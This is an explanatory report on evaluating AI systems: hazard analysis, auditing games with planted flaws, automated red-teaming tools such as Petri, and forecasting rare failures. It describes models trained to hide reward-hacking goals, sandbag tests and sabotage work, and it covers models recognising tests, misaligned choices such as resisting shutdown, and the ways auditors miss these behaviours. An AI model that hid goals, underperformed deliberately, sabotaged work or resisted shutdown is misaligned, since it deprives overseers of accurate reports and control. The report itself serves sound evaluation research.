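- H2: An outgoing message commits the firm to something it has not decided or no longer wants.
- H3: An urgent message has no answer, and the staff believe it has one.

Turning a hazard around gives a constraint, such as "an outgoing message must match the firm's current decision".

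The second stage is a diagram of the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. An IT manager sets the assistant's permissions and receives its logs. A buyer tells the assistant what to answer. The assistant writes the reply, and anything worth more than 5,000 euros waits in a queue until a manager releases it. Each of these controllers has a process model, its own picture of the situation, which may be out of date.

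In the third stage, the analysts take every command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the assistant's replies to suppliers, the results might look like this:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | An offer lapses at 5 p.m. while the buyer believes the assistant has accepted it | H3 |
| It happens and causes harm | The assistant confirms a price rise that nobody agreed to | H2 |
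| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An acceptance goes out after the buyer has chosen another supplier | H2 |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The assistant keeps answering for a buyer who has returned from leave and is negotiating by phone | H2 |

The second row contains the confirmed price rise, which the firm's threat model had missed. It is there only because somebody listed unwanted obligations as a loss.

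### A correct reply sent too late

In the fourth stage, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For the third row, suppose the buyer asks the assistant on Monday to accept an offer of 40 chairs for 9,000 euros. The assistant writes an accurate acceptance, which waits in the queue because the manager is travelling. On Tuesday the supplier emails to say delivery will take ten weeks, and the buyer orders 40 chairs elsewhere. On Wednesday the manager reads the acceptance, sees nothing wrong with it and releases it, so the firm has now ordered 80 chairs.

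There was no attacker, and the reply said what the buyer had asked for and went to the right address. Separate tests of the assistant and the queue would probably have passed. However, no feedback told the manager that the buyer's decision had changed, and the queue, which the firm had added as a safeguard, introduced the two-day delay. A list of attacks would give no reason to examine this sequence. FMEA might reveal it if an analyst listed late approval as a failure of the queue, but the queue was working as designed by holding the message until someone approved it.

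The same unsafe action could have other causes, such as an outage at the email provider or a cancellation in a separate thread. For the case above, the send tool could return a drafted reply to the buyer if the supplier has written again since it was drafted. This check would miss a phone call from the supplier, so the firm might also make drafts expire after a day. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on safety engineering for machine learning, recommends repeating the analysis after each change to the control structure. For example, an expired draft could cause the missed offer in the first row of the table.

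Doshi and colleagues worked through a similar failure in a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The researchers used their adapted STPA to derive the requirements that notifications leave out private details and that every attendee promptly hear about a change.

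Doshi and colleagues then turned these requirements into rules that software outside the model could enforce. One keeps private data out of emails to people who aren't entitled to it, and another requires an email to each attendee after every change. Alloy, a program that checks every sequence of steps up to a fixed length in a formal model, quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. It checked only a simplified model of the agent, since the researchers had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls. The rules also depend on correct privacy labels, which the researchers want tool providers to supply.

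### Comparing the hazards that different methods find

Rismani and colleagues made an early direct comparison of FMEA and STPA on generative AI. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. Rismani then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the product in an artist's work. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

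FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. The matching totals of 47 are little more than a coincidence, because the lists were incomplete and the two methods count different things. Both analyses found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. The STPA lists also included failures between teams, such as one team delivering its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. However, the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other.

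Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set FMEA aside because it concentrates on individual components. They applied three other methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents:

- With STECA, a way of checking early plans for gaps, they found duties that had no named owner.
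- With STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent could arrive too late.
- With FRAM, a way of studying how ordinary variations in work combine, they found that monitoring could remain tuned to the old model after an upgrade.

The last problem could affect the email firm's filters whenever the developer replaces the model. The three methods direct attention to different things, so their different findings are unsurprising and are a reason to use more than one method. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and listed different hazards. They also had no operational data to confirm that the hazards they found occur in practice.

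Mylius applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had sketched a safety argument. He found causes of failure that the sketch had not made explicit, such as security staff who lack the authority to enforce a shutdown. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. To indicate the effort involved, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgement was made in hindsight.

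### Language models as analysts

Going through every command four times is tedious, and several research groups have used language models to do it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

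Researchers had five models from 2024 and 2025 analyze an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. When the researchers reran the four models other than GPT-4o, the totals mostly changed little. A firm could therefore get a stable total from one model and a list four times as long from another. The experiment measured thoroughness, not correctness, so it doesn't show how many of the 183 were real hazards or how many the shorter list missed.

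The blank entries also cover only the commands that the model put in its own control structure. If the model leaves out the email firm's approval queue, the tool will never create an entry for a late approval.

Models can produce poor analyses in other ways, such as citing safety standards that don't exist. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke such errors. Giving the model 21 rules written for this kind of analysis raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless made no measurable difference. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up drafting of an FMEA but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. People still need to check the results, particularly if they plan to rank failures by those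 scores.

### Limits and the defenders' reply

Rismani and colleagues warn that false assumptions about the system make the whole analysis less accurate. A deployer is especially likely to make such assumptions because the developer runs part of the system. The deployer may also be wrong about its own staff. For example, the email firm's diagram shows a manager reading each reply, but in practice he might approve 30 at a time on his phone.

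The people who would know this are often absent. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), an interviewee said his team usually left a designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Other interviews in that study suggested that teams often skip hazard analysis because they expect it to take too long.

The lists also grow quickly. Fifteen commands produce 60 questions, many with several possible causes, and STPA has no built-in score for ranking the answers. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because, without data on frequency and consequences, scores would have looked more reliable than they were. Mylius suggests choosing the most important losses first and following only the branches that lead to them. That saves work, but the list will omit any failure that leads only to losses that were not chosen.

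The quality of an analysis is also hard to judge. None of these comparisons had an independent list of true hazards to check the results against, so they can't show what share of the hazards any method finds. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published work, but a hazard that nobody has reported could be a discovery or a mistake. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (2022), a plan for an experiment on whether a team's make-up affects its results, notes that the quality of such an analysis has no formal definition. An experimenter who plants a flaw in a system knows at least one thing the analysts should find.

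Defenders of STPA reply that it reveals interaction failures that component tests can't. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes a common view that STPA covers all the causes older methods identify and more. Leveson and her co-author John Thomas also claim that it finds more causal scenarios in less time, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). But the additional scenarios may not all be correct.

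Fault records give the defenders better support. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 widely used repositories by hand and found that failures in agents rarely stay within one component. Analysts should therefore look beyond single parts, though this doesn't show that STPA would have found those faults. A fault that spreads from a broken part also differs from the chair order, in which nothing was broken.

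A test of the whole email system could also have caught the double order, but only if a tester had left an acceptance in the queue for two days, sent a change of terms from the supplier in the meantime, and then checked whether the acceptance still went out. A tester would probably have had no reason to try that without the third row of the table.

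## Experiments on which search methods find hidden flaws

Neither a red team testing the email assistant nor an analyst working from a diagram has a complete list of its flaws. If the team reports nine flaws after a month, those might be nearly all of the system's flaws or only a tenth of them.

Researchers get around this by planting a flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Software engineers have long used a similar method called error seeding. Suppose a colleague secretly plants ten flaws in the assistant, and the red team finds six of them plus nine real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the team has also found about 60% of the real ones, which would mean there are 15 in total and six are still undiscovered. But if the planted flaws were twice as easy to find, the team has found only 30% of the real ones, and 21 remain.

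### Auditing games with human testers

Experimenters who study language models usually plant one flaw in each model through extra training. In an auditing game, one team prepares the model and another investigates it without knowing what the first team did. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of the four investigating teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

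With only four teams, three successes give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 19% to 99%. Running more games is difficult. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), people who have learned the answer can't play the same game again, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

Testers did much worse in another game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it could, possibly hiding a dangerous ability. The researchers gave a small team five models, two of which were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging.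 With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the two and a half that coin tosses would average.

The testers had done better in a trial game, in which the opposing team made only a token effort. In the real game, that team built its models to defeat the testers' methods. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt, and detection methods seem to have the same weakness. Nobody is deliberately hiding most of the email firm's flaws, so this game is closer to a worst case than to the firm's usual situation.

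Training on a single correct example of the test did work on both sandbagging models, which then showed their full ability. But the training sometimes also raised the scores of harmless models, so it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. The method also requires the ability to train the model, which a deployer renting it through an API may not have.

### The loop of automated red teaming

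Automated testers can play the same game any number of times, because each new run starts without knowledge of the answer. Most of them work in a loop:

1. A model called the auditor writes a test input, such as an email in which a supplier asks the assistant to confirm new terms.
2. The target, in this case the assistant, answers. The auditor may continue the conversation for several turns.
3. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for unwanted behaviour.
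4. A diversity rule pushes the next input away from what the search has already tried.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool with an auditor and a judge of this kind. The auditor simulates the target's environment as it goes, including the results of tool calls, and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. The judge scores each transcript on 36 dimensions. But a person has to write the seed instructions for each scenario. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing scenarios from scratch, though they could turn one seed into several variants. Petri can therefore look for new triggers of a listed hazard much faster than a person could, but it is less likely to find a hazard that nobody has thought to write a seed for.

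The target may also recognise from its artificial surroundings that it is being tested. Anthropic measured how often a judge, shown a Petri transcript next to a real one, mistook the test for the real one. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in one set of coding scenarios. The rate would be 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. A deployer has an advantage here because it can test with its own system prompt and tools.

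The tools have changed quickly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new safeguards to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. With version 3.0, Anthropic connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

### Why a high success rate can mean low coverage

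Without a diversity rule, the loop tends to repeat whatever worked last time. In a hypothetical example, the email assistant has ten failure modes and two searches run 100 tests each.

| Search | Failures found | Different failure modes | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats what works | 60 | 2 | 60% | 20% |
| Moves on after each find | 12 | 6 | 12% | 60% |

A manager who compared success rates would pick the search that reported two flaws thirty times each. In practice, the manager couldn't calculate the last column, because nobody would know there were ten failure modes. The manager could still count the different failure modes each search had found, and that count would favour the other search.

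Diversity rules may not measure the kind of variety that matters. Fifty emails on fifty subjects can all probe the same weakness. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the user sets the variety directly. A setting of 0.2 for 50 tests produces ten distinct scenarios, plus four variations of each. If the target treats the variations alike, the 50 tests provide only as much evidence as ten would, as with the ten email templates earlier.

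### How often automated auditors find a planted flaw

Anthropic tested an automated investigator on the model from the 2025 game with human teams. Anthropic reports that a single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%. Winning the game required tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data, and few deployers have either. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

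Another agent built tests for a behaviour that the researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A further agent looked broadly for anything concerning and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged. The targets and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the agents did much better when they knew what to look for. This suggests that the paper-based methods of hazard analysis are useful for directing tests.

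Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare search tools on more than one target. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or agreeing with users who are wrong, in four ways each, which gave 56 models. They trained each model on either sample conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train it not to confess.

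An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. The researchers counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. This is generous, since a firm would have to look into all ten. The table gives the share of successful runs for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
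| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and model-written user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers. Without a helper, text completion and similar techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

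Petri and chat were better at finding different flaws, which the overall rates don't show. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. It identified an excessive concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. There is a case for using more than one search method, as there is with methods of hazard analysis.

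An agent could also misinterpret the evidence it had. One model's planted behaviour was to become drastically more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

The most successful tools didn't require access to the model's internals, which is encouraging for deployers, although a hosted model's API may not allow raw text completion. Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

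### How ProEval looks for regions of failure

Petri's auditor chooses what to try next based on the conversation so far. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in April, instead chooses with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how badly the target will do on each input, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The Gaussian process learns from other models' results on the same questions, or from results on questions with similar meanings. If the target fails on one question, the predicted risk rises for similar questions.

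ProEval then gives each possible input x a priority:

priority(x) = variance(x) if prediction(x) + β × uncertainty(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

λ is the threshold score for a failure, the uncertainty is the square root of the variance, and β controls how cautious the search is. For example, the email firm might set λ = 0.5 and β = 0 and have three candidate emails. The first has a predicted score of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01, so it will almost certainly fail, and the firm would learn little from testing it. The second has a predicted score of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09. The third has a variance of 0.2, but its predicted score of 0.3 is below the threshold. ProEval would test the second email, because it will probably fail and the result is still uncertain.

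ProEval can also give likely failures to a language model as examples and ask for a new, harder question. The new questions tend to resemble the examples, so another version of the method chooses a topic separately. It adds a bonus for neglected topics to each topic's failure rate:

failure rate + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the number of tests so far and n is the number on that topic. Suppose 20 of the first 25 tests were about invoices and eight of them failed, while the other five were about meetings and one failed. Invoices score 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 and meetings score 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the next test is about meetings, even though invoice tests have failed twice as often.

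Huang and colleagues tried to make Gemini 2.5 Flash fail on StrategyQA questions, which need several unstated steps of reasoning, and on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The table gives the failure rate, followed by a diversity score in brackets, where higher means more varied. The ProEval rows are for the version that works directly from the meanings of the questions.

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
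|---|---|---|
| Random choice of existing questions | 17.3% (0.59) | 7.0% (0.59) |
| ProEval's choice of existing questions | 48.0% (0.54) | 30.0% (0.55) |
| New questions, unguided | 30.3% (0.64) | 7.3% (0.69) |
| New questions, ProEval's examples | 40.3% (0.71) | 27.7% (0.73) |
| New questions, ProEval's examples and topics | 26.0% (0.74) | 31.3% (0.73) |

The researchers report that ProEval found two to five times as many failures as other methods of generating questions. Its lead on mathematics was about that large and came from choosing good examples, since the same instructions with randomly chosen examples had a failure rate of only 6.3%. On StrategyQA the lead was small, and the version with topics found fewer failures than unguided generation. However, the unguided questions were less varied, and ProEval's lead on StrategyQA was much larger when it tested other models. With GPT-5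 as the target, a version of ProEval with topics found failures in 18.9% of tests, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation.

The highest StrategyQA failure rate in the table, 48.0%, comes with the lowest diversity score in that column. This measured result shows the same pattern as the invented example with ten failure modes, but is less extreme. The diversity score is only a rough substitute for coverage, because it measures variety in subjects and meanings, not in causes of failure.

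The email firm would have trouble reproducing these results. ProEval's predictions rely on records of how other models performed, and the firm has no record of how a dozen other models handled its suppliers' emails. The experiment also used questions with correct answers, but nobody has an answer key for whether a reply commits the firm to something it hasn't decided.

### People and automated testers on the same models

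Three of four human teams found the hidden goal of the model from the 2025 game, while the combined automated investigators found it in 42% of attempts. The comparison is rough, and the confidence interval for the human teams includes 42%, so we can't tell from these results whether the human teams or the automated investigators are better.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person adds to an automated audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models. Petri tested all five with roughly 700 seed instructions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such results in Anthropic's real audits, studied the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's reports and average scores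 pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

Petri had found the evidence against the other two, and its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the average scores hid that evidence. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score eight points higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.04 points. Bowman found most of the incriminating transcripts by reading those with the highest scores. The email firm could have someone read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts from each round of tests, whatever the average.

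The experiment had no group working without Petri, so it doesn't show how well a person would have done alone. It was easy in some respects, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything and some sabotage spilled over into work unrelated to Anthropic. It was harder than a real audit in another respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri's scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if they had been compared with a released model.

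### Errors of automated judges

Bowman could rely on Petri's scores for single transcripts, but judge models vary in how closely they match human scores. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with people more consistently on very high and very low scores than on those in the middle.

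These figures probably make the judge look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had refined its instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. A correlation also doesn't measure the share of failures that a judge misses, which the firm would need to know to bound its failure rate.

When asked to score the same transcript five times, the Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge may make the same mistake each time. In its tests with Petri, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges, in every combination, and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. A firm can reduce that bias by choosing a judge from a different developer than the model being tested.

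Changing the judge helps less when the judge and the target share a misconception. In the ProEval study, Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions themselves and found that eight of the reference answers, which Gemini 3 Pro had supplied, were wrong. On five of these questions, the target gave the same wrong answer, so the automated check would have marked it correct. They conclude that their failure rates are, if anything, too low.

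False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Of the email firm's 10,000 summaries a day, 100 are wrong. A judge that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries would flag 90 bad ones and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. Still, the staff would have to read only 585 summaries to find 90 errors, compared with about 9,000 without the judge.

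### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Training a model to do one strange thing changes it in a small and recognisable way, and a natural flaw may leave no such concentrated trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues examined 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs. An automated agent could often work out what the extra training had been about by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it.

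The finding is relevant to tests by chat, even though the tester in that study needs access to the model's internals, which most deployers don't have. In AuditBench, text completion achieved its best results, over 80%, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Some of that success probably came from getting a model to reproduce its training documents. Reproducing documents wouldn't reveal the assistant's habit of turning refusals into acceptances, because no document describes it.

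Researchers have tried to answer the objection by making planted flaws harder to find or more natural. AuditBench plants flaws in several ways for this reason, though the drop from 51.3% to 22.2% means that no single success rate applies to flaws in general. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that results from studying the internals of models with planted flaws depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. It proposes checking that a model's internal activity looks natural before using the model as a test case.

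Some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones because the experimenters trained the models to hide them, as Taylor and colleagues say of their sandbagging models. When the email assistant makes a clumsy commitment to a supplier, by contrast, it does nothing to hide it.

Automated auditors have also found flaws that nobody planted. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness. Bloom found a natural flaw by accident, in a test with planted ones. Gupta and colleagues planted ten behaviours, and Bloom could distinguish the altered model from an unaltered copy for all but one. The exception was a model whose system prompt told it to promote itself, because the unaltered model promoted itself just as much.

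Those results show that automated auditors can find natural flaws, but not how many they miss, which is what planted flaws were meant to measure. One way to measure misses on natural flaws is to use flaws that experts have already found. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) did this with 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Experts had corrected 17 of the tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 45.8% of the known errors from the task definitions alone. It found 66.7% when it also received summaries of agents' attempts at the tasks, but the same summaries made two other models do worse. These errors were in test questions, not in a deployed system, and the experts may have missed some.

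Nearly all the experiments planted flaws in a model's behaviour, and none planted one in the way a model, an approval queue and a busy manager work together, so they provide little evidence about failures like the double order of chairs. The email firm could run a small experiment itself, since Gupta and colleagues needed only a system prompt to create their ten flawed models. Someone at the firm could take a test copy of the system, add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to accept any delivery date a supplier proposes, and lengthen the delay in the approval queue to two days. If the red team then spent a week on the copy and reported only prompt injections, the firm would know that its tests can miss both kinds of flaw.

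## Studies that forecast rare failures before release

The email firm can learn what its tests miss by planting flaws, but not how often each failure will happen once staff rely on the assistant. The firm's estimate, based on short, tidy test emails, was 20 times too low. Researchers have tried several ways of making better estimates before release, and some later checked how far off their estimates were.

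### Measuring how close each query came to failing

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses. If a query sent 1,000 times produces three harmful answers, its elicitation probability, p, is about 0.3%. Two sets of test queries could both produce no harmful answers in a single run, even if one contained several queries with a p of 1% and the other had none above one in a billion. The rule of three would give both sets the same bound, although the first is much more worrying.

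The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast the highest p among the queries a model will receive in use, the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every query once. That chance can be high even if every p is low. For example, the chance is 63% with 100,000 queries that each have a p of one in 100,000.

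### Extending a line to 100,000 queries

The method first turns each test query's p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. A higher p gives a higher score, and every score converts back to a p between 0 and 1, so extending a line of scores can't produce a probability outside that range.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above some value ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of S falls along a straight line:

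log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They estimate a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, this gives Q = −(log n + b)/a. Converting the score back gives

−log p = e^(−Q) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The threshold value of −log p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

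| Number of queries, n | −log p | Score | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

If the tester had sent each of the 1,000 queries only once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the worst of 100,000 queries should fail about once in 60 attempts, and an attacker who found it would have a 50% chance of success after about 40 attempts.

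### How far off the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models would answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

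The forecast probability for the worst query was off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

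The method did better at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, where it was off by a factor of six or seven on average. It also tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the worst query's p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A deployer usually can't calculate the probability of a fixed sentence through an API, and a harmful answer can take many forms anyway. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 where failures were especially rare, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In some cases, no test query failed more than half the time but some later query did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases.

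In another experiment, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales, law and medicine. They then measured how often each one led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of p for the worst system prompt had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may be weak evidence of what it would do in open-ended work.

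These results all assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. The email firm's tidy test emails broke that assumption, so even a carefully fitted straight line would have been wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test, but later queries may still differ because attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it. The method is also sensitive to chance, since ten queries determine the whole line. Nobody has checked it at the scale of billions of queries, and the largest samples in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test.

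### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Sampling hundreds of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling only a handful can miss harmful ones. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

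Their remedy is importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, so that harmful answers become common. Then they correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the unsafe version

The estimate of p is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers, with harmless answers counting as zero. Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully in 250 of 500 attempts, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate is then 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would probably contain no failures. In the experiments, the technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy.

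The researchers also had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of responding harmfully to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the request asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance was 19%. So an accurate p for one wording can be a poor estimate for another wording of the same request.

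Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers could use it, but the email firm couldn't. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that works through an API and reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens, RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It makes small changes to those prompts to get a new set of 1,000, all with answers at least as long as the shortest answer from the 100, and then again keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers.

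With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last set reached 20,000. Each selection keeps one prompt in ten, so the estimated rate of answers that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 requests. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such answers.

However, the random prompts don't resemble anything an employee would write. Each is a string of 40 tokens that a formula picks from another model's vocabulary, and switching to a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment, and they have tested the method only on overlong and repetitive answers. The method could help a firm compare how easily two models run up a large bill, but the email firm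 still needs realistic inputs to forecast wrong summaries.

### Replaying conversations with the next model

OpenAI has an enormous supply of realistic inputs in its users' past conversations with ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use them to forecast how a new model will behave. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
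2. Have the new model write the next answer, in surroundings as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and record how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

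The audit samples requests that users have already made, so nobody has to imagine what they might ask. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mostly on whether the sample is large enough and whether the audit can detect what is in it.

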